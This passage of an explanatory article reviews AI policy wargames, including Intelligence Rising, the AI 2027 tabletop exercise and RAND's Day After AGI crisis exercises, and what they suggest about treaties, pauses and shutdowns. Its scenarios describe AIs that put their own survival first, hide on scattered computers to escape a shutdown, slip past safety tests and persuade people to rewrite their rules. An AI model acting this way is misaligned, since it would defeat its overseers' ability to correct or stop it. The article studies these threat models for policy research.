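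The call for guarantees is perhaps the study's most interesting proposal, but also one of its least tested. The researchers infer the need for guarantees from games that went wrong without them, and don't describe a game in which rival states signed one and the winner kept it.

Such a guarantee would be hard to enforce because a winner that no longer needed anyone's consent could break it. The researchers suggest building safeguards into the AI systems and letting other parties check that the developers have done so. Rival states would then have to open up some of their most sensitive technology to each other, which the researchers say has no precedent.

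The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If China finished first and forbade Western states to build their own systems, those states might have to rely on Chinese AI designed to respect censorship and surveillance. They might not feel independent in practice, even though they would be in law. Some governments also have aims that conflict with any guarantee of autonomy, and the researchers mention China's claim to Taiwan and Russia's attempts to annex its neighbours' territory.

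### Disruption of the chip supply

Computing power became a source of conflict in most games. In "around a third of the most recent games", it was the main reason for China's actions against Taiwan and led the Chinese military to seize the factories of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker. This is the closest the researchers come to a rate for any of these patterns, though they don't say which games they count as recent.

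Losing Taiwanese chips set American and other Western companies back significantly, and China could benefit if it managed to restart the factories. But the researchers say that disruptions slowed AI more often than they stopped it, and that Taiwan rarely decided the game. The researchers may have underestimated the damage, because the games assumed that new TSMC factories in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027. They later learned that 2028 was more likely.

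The games suggest that restricting chips can buy time for safety research but also make a treaty harder to reach, because disruptions caused instability and mistrust. In Time's account of the Paris game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour. Gruetzemacher, the facilitator, told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That was the facilitator's judgement, and a different facilitator might have let the Chinese team decide how to respond.

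### Recommendations for governments and companies

Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise companies and states to begin by agreeing on the extreme risks they share. Joint ventures would be a good first step, followed by binding agreements with technical verification. Governments should consider strict regulation even before scientists agree on the danger or have strong evidence of harm. The regulation might need to cover chipmakers and governments' own AI research as well as AI companies.

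The researchers also see a case for making companies disclose more about their work, at least to officials. They want governments to employ enough technical experts to form a view without relying on company lobbyists. In their view, leaders should expect surprises and allow for a lot of uncertainty, even when planning only a few years ahead.

Their most controversial advice is to assess nationalisation early. They suggest that the United States may want to prepare the legal options now, with ample safeguards and attention to the companies' concerns, so that leaders could act at very short notice. The games give this some support, because American attempts to nationalise usually came late and often ended in weaker partnerships. It is much less certain that a takeover would make deployment safer, because the favourable evidence comes from so few games.

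The advice on verification and early regulation has a broader basis, since broken promises and late policies appeared in most games. The recommendations leave out guarantees of autonomy, even though the researchers consider them very important elsewhere in the study. They call such agreements understudied, and may have felt they didn't yet know enough to tell a government what to sign.

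## Accounts from players of the AI 2027 tabletop exercise

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In the darker of the story's two endings, the systems become superintelligent in December 2027, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI.

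The project also runs a tabletop exercise in which players take over the story partway through. The exercise covers months, while a game of Intelligence Rising covers eight to twelve years. One player also takes the role of the AI, which Intelligence Rising doesn't include.

### Roles, rounds and dice

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours, works for 8 to 14 people and begins in April 2027. At the start, the leading American company has just built a "superhuman coder", which can do the work of the best human programmer in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides.

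The project starts here because it considers this the last point in its scenario where the forecast is even close to robust. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automates research engineering, and that no AI company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out soon. After April 2027, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

The exercise can't test two of the goals that matter most to governments, securing model weights and regulating early, because the weights have been stolen and the chance to regulate early has passed before the first turn. Players who leave convinced that laboratories need better security learned this from the briefing rather than from playing.

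The roles vary between sessions. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists roles for the US government, an AI company's leadership and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. This version opens in January 2028, nine months later than the original. Players should act as their characters realistically would, given what they know and want. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain.

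A turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The original exercise starts roughly nine months before superintelligence, so if each turn covers three months, players have an hour and a half to notice the danger, negotiate a treaty and carry it out. Playing through the same nine months at one month a turn would take four and a half hours, which is longer than the session.

Before play begins, the person playing the AI rolls dice to determine the AI's goals, which may match human goals, conflict with them, or do some of each. The roll reflects the project's belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want.

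The roll also affects how useful a policy looks, because a pause achieves little if the dice produce a friendly AI. How often pauses help therefore depends partly on the odds the designers chose, which the players' accounts don't include.

### More than 30 runs and a thin record

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 of these exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people. The project has since reported more than 30 runs. It also mentions "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people, which is less precise but consistent, since 25 sessions of 8 to 14 people would have 200 to 350 places. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

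According to the organisers' one-paragraph summary of the results, most runs end with somebody developing superintelligence. Sometimes governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some runs and is misaligned in others, pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war.

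The summary doesn't give counts of treaties, pauses or shutdowns. If most runs end in superintelligence, most groups either didn't try to prevent it or tried and failed, but we can't tell which. Even the study of Intelligence Rising is much more informative.

The remaining evidence is a handful of personal accounts, and people are probably more likely to write about a game that shocked them than about a dull one. Some details are also missing because at least one game took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it.

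The exercises and the scenario also influenced each other. *AI 2027* says that running the exercises forced its writers to be much more concrete than usual and improved their sense of the strategic landscape. The finished scenario then set the starting position and the pace of AI progress for later players. A run that turns out like *AI 2027* is therefore only weak evidence that the scenario is realistic.

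### Playing a superintelligence

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. Other players took the roles of the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler's character became more capable each round, including at training its own successors.

His dice came up badly for the humans. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose.

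Adler admits that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than those of such a system, and dice could not correct for this. A win against a human playing an AI is therefore little evidence that people could defeat a real one. A facilitator can also make the AI too powerful by letting it do anything its player claims a superintelligence could do. Human defeats are most credible when the AI wins by ordinary means, such as exploiting a rivalry or a slow response.

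Players who want a peaceful ending may sign treaties more readily than the officials they portray would. Adler writes that the group hoped to steer events to such an ending, while according to the Montréal notice, the aim is the most plausible future.

Adler wrote in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025 that the game had changed how he thinks about AI risk.

### A shutdown that came too late

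Prominent AI thinkers and former government officials attended another game in Washington. The AI went rogue conspicuously, which gave the players a very clear warning. They responded by shutting down AI internationally, even unplugging the servers.

The group still lost. One player recalls that they took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few scattered computers.

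Many people who work on AI safety hope that a clear warning will lead to a shutdown. The players adopted one and kept to it, but it didn't save them, largely because of the delay. The game therefore supports preparing a shutdown before any warning arrives. Officials in RAND's exercises asked for such options.

However, the starting position made a late shutdown likely to fail. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds as early as January 2027 that its AI might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company has a better system by the time the exercise opens, so a plan to shut down the AI after a visible disaster may start after the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

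The group also didn't play out the AI's victory. The players forecast it at the end, when they largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else by hacking, manipulating people or using some method nobody had thought of. Players who doubted that an AI could do much from a few computers might have called the same position a narrow win.

When the players unplugged everything, they also lost any AI that might have helped them hunt for the rogue one. A government might instead keep some systems running for defence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that if people solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, their AIs can compete for power as effectively as rogue ones, so the side with more resources should prevail. But a government in this crisis would not have solved that problem, so it would be betting that the systems it kept had not gone rogue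 too. It might also feel compelled to keep building stronger ones for as long as it suspected that a rogue AI was hiding.

### A pause led by Washington and one led by Beijing

One participant played in two games in which a single government badly wanted a pause. In the first, the US administration was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The set-up resembled "Plan A", the project's later policy proposal.

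In the second game, "Optimal China", China's leaders were the worried and competent ones. They considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The American companies, the AI safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expect them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

The participant attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had far more computing power and international influence. If talks failed, it would probably win the race and China would probably lose, with both facing some risk that AI would take over. China was therefore happy to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

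Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the future is worth 100 points, and both countries get nothing if AI takes over. If there is no deal and no takeover, the United States gets 90 points and China gets 10. Both governments put the chance of a takeover at 40% without a pause and 10% with one. Without a deal, the United States can expect 54 points and China 6. With a pause, they can expect 90 points between them. The United States gains from any deal that gives it more than 60% of that total, and China from any deal that gives it more than about 7%, so a wide range of deals would benefit both.

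Now suppose the American president thinks the risk is 10% with or without a pause. The United States expects 81 points if it keeps racing, so it will accept a pause only if it gets more than 90% of the future. China would still gain from a share of 7% to 10%, but a government that finds American dominance unacceptable would be unlikely to sign such a deal. China's fear of AI doesn't help it here, because the outcome depends on whether the stronger side is afraid.

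This is close to the participant's conclusion that China had nothing to offer a United States that refused to compromise, even if China led in safety research and put all its resources into catching up on computing power. For supporters of a pause, persuading the leading country's government may therefore matter more than persuading its rival's.

Kokotajlo accepts that China's position was difficult but thinks it could have played more boldly and pushed harder for a deal early on. He would like to run the game again to see whether China can win. In the example, China would have to make racing less attractive to the United States. If it could credibly threaten to reduce the American prize from 90 points to 60, the unworried president would expect only 54 points without a deal, which would again leave plenty of room for agreement. A threat of that size could also start a war. The late start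 leaves China little time for threats or diplomacy.

The AI Futures Project had already told a similar story in the race ending of *AI 2027*. China falls three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions for a pause treaty. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. This bargaining logic may well be right, but the game doesn't test it independently, because the people running it already believe it.

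### How the AIs won

The humans in "Optimal China" had no treaty, and their safety tests also failed. The AI sought power but observed some ethical limits. American laboratories tested it mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided anyway, and missed the danger. This single failure suggests that a law requiring safety tests achieves little if the tests target the wrong behaviour. It is useful evidence because Intelligence Rising produced almost none on audits. The participant knows of no good real-world tests for power-seeking or persuasion, partly because realistic test environments are hard to build.

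The AIs gained much of their power by giving advice. Everyone important soon needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own aims. An AI that followed its written rules and accepted correction could still become dangerous, because it could persuade people to rewrite the rules to suit its values. The participant isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

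A power struggle inside an American laboratory added to the trouble. Its outcome depended on who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. The laboratory had about 20% of the world's AIs at first and more than half at one point. Companies that promise restraint may need to decide in advance who can change those instructions and who can block a change.

Missile strikes also destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining computing power. This complicates any plan to enforce a pause by attacking data centres, since the attack makes the surviving chip factories a more valuable target.

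### Why the two games don't settle the matter

The games differed in more than which country proposed the pause, so they don't establish that a pause works if the United States leads it and fails if China does. The AI's goals come from a random draw, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous AI in one game than in the other. The facilitator's view of how persuasive an AI can be could also have changed the result. At least one participant had played before.

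Making Beijing the worried government instead of Washington also changes both who proposes the pause and whether the leading country is afraid. To separate these effects, the organisers would need a game in which both governments are worried and China proposes the pause. If that pause succeeded, it would suggest that American fear matters more than whether the United States makes the proposal.

Chance alone could easily produce a pair like this. If a pause has a 50% chance of success whoever leads it, the American attempt will succeed and the Chinese one fail in a quarter of such pairs. With five games of each type, the probability that every American attempt would succeed and every Chinese one fail by chance is only 1 in 1,024.

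The games also don't show that a government would choose a pause, because the organisers gave one side a strong wish for it. They do show something about the later stages, since the agreement in the American-led game lasted and the humans won, whereas most agreements to slow down in Intelligence Rising collapsed. This may be because the president in the American-led game was very worried and very competent, and the organisers don't expect a real president like that.

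### Animal campaigners in a great-power crisis

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* adapts the exercise to a goal that has little to do with AI safety. The organisation, which is concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, wanted to know whether animal campaigners' methods would survive rapid AI progress. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 and played four rounds over three hours. They took the roles of governments, AI laboratories, farming companies, campaigners, funders and the media.

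The game began in January 2029 with China promoting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens domestically and in parts of Africa. Campaigners organised large protests in several African regions, but consumers cared more about cheap and plentiful food. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for farms. The strike succeeded briefly, until the company had AGI and could replace them. The US government then ordered the company to fire them. Work on welfare standards inside the new farms also began well, but slowed because no law or retailer required it.

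The United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed, and by the last round both sides were close to a world war. Fear of war and food shortages pushed animal welfare aside. Alternative proteins did better because governments could treat them as a secure food supply, except in the United States, which had banned cultivated meat in the first round. A campaign goal may last longer in a crisis if it also serves something governments urgently want.

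The animal campaigners' failure is only modest evidence against their methods. One player said the animal groups were badly underprepared and doubted that anyone had planned a strategy beforehand. The organisers call their opening scenario amateurish and say that next time they would have players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. An earlier game also ended in escalation between the United States and China, but the two games had similar scenarios, which may explain the shared outcome.

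### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project also tests policies without players. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer must keep asking what happens next and whether each government or company would really behave that way, given what it wants. The project says many proposals for handling AGI fail at this point.

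Some policy goals turn out to have no content. Advocates of the "democratic, multinational development" of AGI, for example, may not be able to describe what anybody would do. Other goals rest on a poor analogy. Retraining programmes helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but AGI might also learn the jobs people are retraining for. "Beat China" doesn't specify what the winner would do with its lead in the year before China catches up.

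The project's most useful example comes from its own work on a story in which the United States and China agree to a pause before either has a superhuman coder. While writing it, the team realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed their current policy priorities. Intelligence Rising's facilitators also want strict verification, but the story adds that the tools have to be ready before negotiators need them.

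Legal liability for AI companies is a more debatable case. The project imagines OpenBrain using an AI that makes research 50 times faster but may be misaligned, with a Chinese rival two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using the AI, it could lose control of it, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it wouldn't resolve this dilemma. Supporters could reply that liability is for more ordinary harms, such as misuse. The project accepts this and suggests that supporters of such partial measures describe a future where their measure matters, then ask how likely that future is.

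Writing a story takes little effort and can expose a missing step before anybody spends four hours playing. Its main weakness is that the writer controls both sides and can make China sign an agreement whenever the plot needs it. In the exercise, a player with other aims can refuse, and the project values its exercise partly because each player pursues the interests of a different character. A policy that fails even in a story written by the person proposing it is probably in trouble, but success in that story is only weak evidence for the policy. The project agrees that a plausible story isn't enough to justify a policy.

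The project also warns that people tend to find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Scenario writers can become overconfident or design policies for only one future, so the project recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions.

One reader objected that leaders don't always follow their incentives, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, a plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally, provided its author argues that he probably will. That is a fair answer for a written plan, but it is harder to apply in a game, because players who portray leaders as rational may make treaties look more predictable than they are.

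### The Plan A scenario

The AI Futures Project published its own policy story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The story is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries make a verified deal to prevent runaway AI progress, then spend a cautious decade on safety research and on spreading the technology's power widely. Even at this slower pace, the economy in the story roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Thomas Larsen, one of the project's researchers, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the purpose is to spread development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

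Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which is an old and simple idea, and says the project has tried to work out the details. Most of the objections concern those details. The project estimates that a secret AI program would have less than a 10% chance of both escaping detection and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. But a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that China might sign and cheat just to slow the United States down, so even a secret program that never wins could be worth running. The plan's defenders would have to show that the punishment for being caught outweighs that benefit.

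Other readers worried about a discovery that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware, since inspectors who count chips might then miss it. The plan aims to slow algorithmic progress but would also make research ideas public. One critic would restrict the ideas too, and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the discovery and could secretly exploit it. Kokotajlo is open to stricter limits but worries that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He also says "Plan S", a longer halt that the scenario includes as an alternative, might be better than Plan A.

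The American-led game is somewhat encouraging for the plan, but it tested a much shorter pause. An agreement lasting from 2030 to 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and in Intelligence Rising new presidents often abandoned their predecessors' strategies. At least one reader believes the project expects its treaty to collapse eventually. If it did, the plan's success would depend on how far safety research had progressed by then.

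## RAND's repeated crisis exercises on advanced AI

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players advise the US president on an AI emergency that has already begun, and RAND records what they say they would need. By October 2025, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of RAND. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, which works out at about 13 people per session. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its web page for the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*.

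### Two hours advising the president

This exercise method is older than modern AI. RAND used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to information warfare in 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. That year, RAND researchers ran a scenario about a war between Iran and the United States six times in five months, revising it as they went.

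In the AGI series, 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. They don't need to prepare. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Smith and colleagues ask for only light role-play, so someone playing the Treasury secretary should represent the Treasury's interests but doesn't need to imitate any real secretary.

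An expert opens the first turn by briefing the group on the crisis and answering questions. The group discusses its goals, considers options that RAND has written in the name of the committee's staff, and recommends a response. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and the group advises the president again. Before leaving, players judge their first recommendations in light of what they have learned since. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

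RAND usually sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving quickly and the researchers wanted to see what an early crisis might look like. They also doubt that the United States can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, since nobody knows what form its effects will take. They expect policy to develop in response to particular incidents. They may be right, but this design means players never decide whether to regulate AI companies or sign a treaty while there is still plenty of time.

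A notetaker records the issues, capabilities and response plans (which RAND calls "playbooks") that players raise, along with needs that the discussion only implies. RAND analysts then compare the notes from different runs. Some requests in RAND's reports are therefore the analysts' interpretation. For example, when players asked which robots they could shut down, the analysts inferred that the government would need to know which robots were in use.

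Because RAND writes both turns in advance, players never see their advice succeed or fail. If one group recommends switching off every networked robot in the country and another recommends preparing for war with China, both receive the same second turn. The exercise therefore can't show whether the first plan would have contained the crisis or the second would have started a war.

Players also don't have to give anything up to get what they request. Inspections in Intelligence Rising use up scarce policy actions, but a player in a RAND session can ask for backup power systems, faster intelligence and a hotline to Beijing all at once. The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people feel they lack in a crisis, but weak evidence of what they would prioritize and no evidence that any of it would work. RAND uses a separate game, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of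 Tsunami* (2025), to study how states might behave towards each other.

### Robot Insurgency

The best-documented scenario is Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. They set it in late 2025 or early 2026, somewhat sooner than usual.

In the first turn, an unknown attacker takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks in other countries but can't say who is responsible.

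The committee meets again a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents, systems that act on their own, and nobody controls them. They have spread through digital systems worldwide and are beginning to seize factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

All four groups spent the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because the answer determined how the United States should treat China.

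| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent further moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

Players saw these responses as incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help in searching the world's networks. Wrongly guessing who was behind the attack could also rule out the right response later. If the president had treated the attack as Chinese in the first week, American officials would have had to ask Beijing for help in the second, possibly during a military confrontation.

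The scenario offers some support for the idea that a shared danger can bring the United States and China together. Once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI, all four groups of players considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They also wanted officials to have set up a back channel to Beijing beforehand, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. But nobody played China, so we can't tell from these runs whether it would have responded.

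A back channel between the US and China might be worth having whoever is responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, the two governments would need to talk to avoid a wider war, and if terrorists had, they would need to share evidence. A back channel is also much easier to set up than a treaty.

### Actions that don't depend on the culprit

Players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for "no-regret" options, actions worth taking whichever explanation of the crisis proved true. They suggested strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military systems, particularly those used for command and communications. They also proposed isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

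These suggestions are among the most useful results of the exercise, since a government can act on them without first solving the hardest problem in the scenario. But a president could still regret some of them. Isolating a data centre might stop a bank's payments or cut off a hospital's records, and there might turn out to be no hostile AI there. Players knew their emergency measures could do serious economic and social damage, and asked for estimates of it. A president is much less likely to regret strengthening defences before a crisis than disconnecting systems during one.

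All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the US government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They also had no list of the infrastructure that most needed protection, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad.

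Some players wanted manufacturers to build in physical off switches, because a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over a network. The groups that worked backwards from the crisis worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. Their concern is reasonable, because a system that lets officials stop every self-driving car in the country would be a very attractive target for an attacker. Still, the wish for a shutdown plan fits the experience of the AI 2027 players whose international shutdown came too late.

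Besides shutting things down, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, leaving officials with no reliable way to coordinate any of this. The problem seems obvious once somebody mentions it, but three groups didn't, which is a good argument for running a scenario more than once.

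In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI attackers would require AI defenders, and they wanted a plan for developing these during an attack. That could conflict with a shutdown, because the defenders would need working data centres too. Smith and colleagues record both requests but don't describe how players would choose between them.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public and how citizens could help. Some players thought a threat on this scale called for something like civil defence, possibly with people destroying dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

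### Who played the officials

Most players in Robot Insurgency had not held the jobs they were playing. The table below gives the numbers Smith and colleagues report, with totals added.

| Background | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
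| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts from RAND and other organisations made up 33 of the 50 players, including 11 of the 12 in the third run. Many of the opinions in the after-action report are therefore those of researchers imagining what a cabinet would want. They may understand AI better than a typical cabinet member, but they probably know less about what a government department can do in a week.

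The fourth run partly makes up for this, because all 11 players were current or former officials. Players in all four runs, including these officials, asked for a targeted shutdown, backup infrastructure and a channel to China. The officials may not have raised the warning about telecommunications.

The officials weren't a random sample of the government either. RAND began with offices that deal heavily with AI policy, added agencies whose work AGI might affect, and then invited people recommended by other invitees and its own experts. The participants came from a good range of departments, including the Pentagon, State, Treasury and Commerce, but were probably more interested in AI than the members of a real committee would be. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs, so the four groups didn't respond to exactly the same material.

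### Two Moonshots and the choice between racing and agreement

The Two Moonshots scenario deals more directly with the AGI race. US intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs, all with the same format, a committee advising the president.

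Players had trouble deciding whether to believe either claim. China's deadline depended on technical assumptions they couldn't check, and the American company had an obvious interest in saying it had succeeded. Players wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage.

Players also wanted an agreed framework for working with AI companies. To remove constraints on American companies, they often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified government data. Such a substantial public-private partnership would make the laboratories even more valuable targets for spies. A company asking for help can't easily refuse conditions, so a government could ask for better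 security and independent safety tests in return.

Players disagreed about how to handle China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or working against China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an entente, a broad understanding between the two countries.

The "Optimal China" game suggested that a pause depends on whether the stronger country fears AI. Two Moonshots is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because players only had to recommend an understanding with China, not negotiate one. If the pattern holds in a real crisis, American policy could depend on which advisers happen to take part in the discussion.

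Players disagreed partly because they defined "AGI" differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Two advisers could agree about the risks of AI and still give the president opposite advice because they disagreed about what the company had built. An agreed test for AGI might stop officials from abandoning normal procedures because of a company's marketing, though it wouldn't settle whether to race.

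### Cyber Surprise and the temptation to strike first

RAND ran six sessions of the Cyber Surprise exercise in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. Players were more willing to take risks in this exercise, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*.

In the scenario, China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in software. American spies, who have long used such flaws to get into Chinese networks, start losing access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others disrupt Taiwan just before a major typhoon that threatens chip production. The evidence points to China, but an AI that has escaped its operators' control or a third party could also be responsible.

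Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought this justified risking retaliation.

The crisis began when China repaired its own software, an almost purely defensive act, yet American players saw it as a reason to attack. This casts doubt on the hope that better defences will make an AI race more stable, although the later attacks on American companies must also have made players less patient. Defence and attack are easier to tell apart in this exercise than in Intelligence Rising, where one score covered both.

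The sessions are also a warning to companies that want to protect their model weights. If experienced Americans consider stealing a Chinese model when they fear falling behind, Chinese officials in a similar position would probably consider stealing an American one.

Players lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO, the rival system, and didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. They asked for playbooks to protect infrastructure, manage economic disruption and coordinate with allies. Understanding LING MAO better might calm a government or confirm its worst fears, and the exercise doesn't show which is more likely.

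### Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the deadliest of the crises. Someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a pandemic. States and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

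The players' top request was better biological surveillance and early warning systems. They also wanted to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Biological surveillance would help against any outbreak, natural or artificial, so it is arguably a no-regret option, although Shenk and colleagues don't call it one.

There was less agreement about the AI itself. Players debated whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The second question matters a great deal to AI companies, because limits on models also affect scientists and businesses with harmless aims. Players recognised this tension between security and progress. They also had to consider how serious an attack or a weapons programme must be before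 the United States responds with threats or force.

The virus is already spreading when the players meet, so restricting AI models would come too late to prevent the outbreak. This may have encouraged players to favour early warning over prevention. To learn whether officials would support limits on AI models, RAND would need a version of the exercise that starts before anyone has made the virus.

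### Business and Civil Society

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* pools RAND's Business and Civil Society games with those from a related scenario, Economic Crisis. It covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included former officials, business and civil society leaders, AI policy experts and think-tank researchers.

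In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also worried about tax revenue. Suppose a company replaces 100 employees who each earned $80,000, paid $15,000 in income tax and will now receive $10,000 in benefits. Lost income tax and new benefits cost the government $2.5 million a year. The company saves $8 million in wages and spends $2 million on AI, so its profit rises by $6 million, but a 20% tax on that raises only $1.2 million. If the company moves the profit abroad, the government may get nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why RAND recommends that countries coordinate their taxes on AI.

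RAND's other economic proposals include monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that it can begin as soon as job losses pass an agreed level. It also suggests piloting shorter working weeks and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Players repeatedly raised the possibility of a few AI companies becoming powerful enough to resist oversight and influence politics. RAND therefore wants governments to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what the companies report. It also recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant companies, with steps ranging from sharing information to emergency intervention.

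In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) are more hopeful about what companies can do. They argue that governments probably can't manage the risks in time alone. They propose that AI developers employ separate risk teams and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Large customers, investors and insurers would reward companies that do this well, while employers and unions would help workers prepare for change.

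This proposal drew on five of RAND's exercises, a review of earlier research and interviews with practitioners. The exercises may be a good source of ideas for companies, but they can't show that a company would honour its commitments while losing customers to a less careful rival. In Intelligence Rising, where players could break promises, those playing companies often did. Pressure from insurers and customers might change that, and a game with adjudicated outcomes could include both groups.

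### Later exercises on unrest and in Europe

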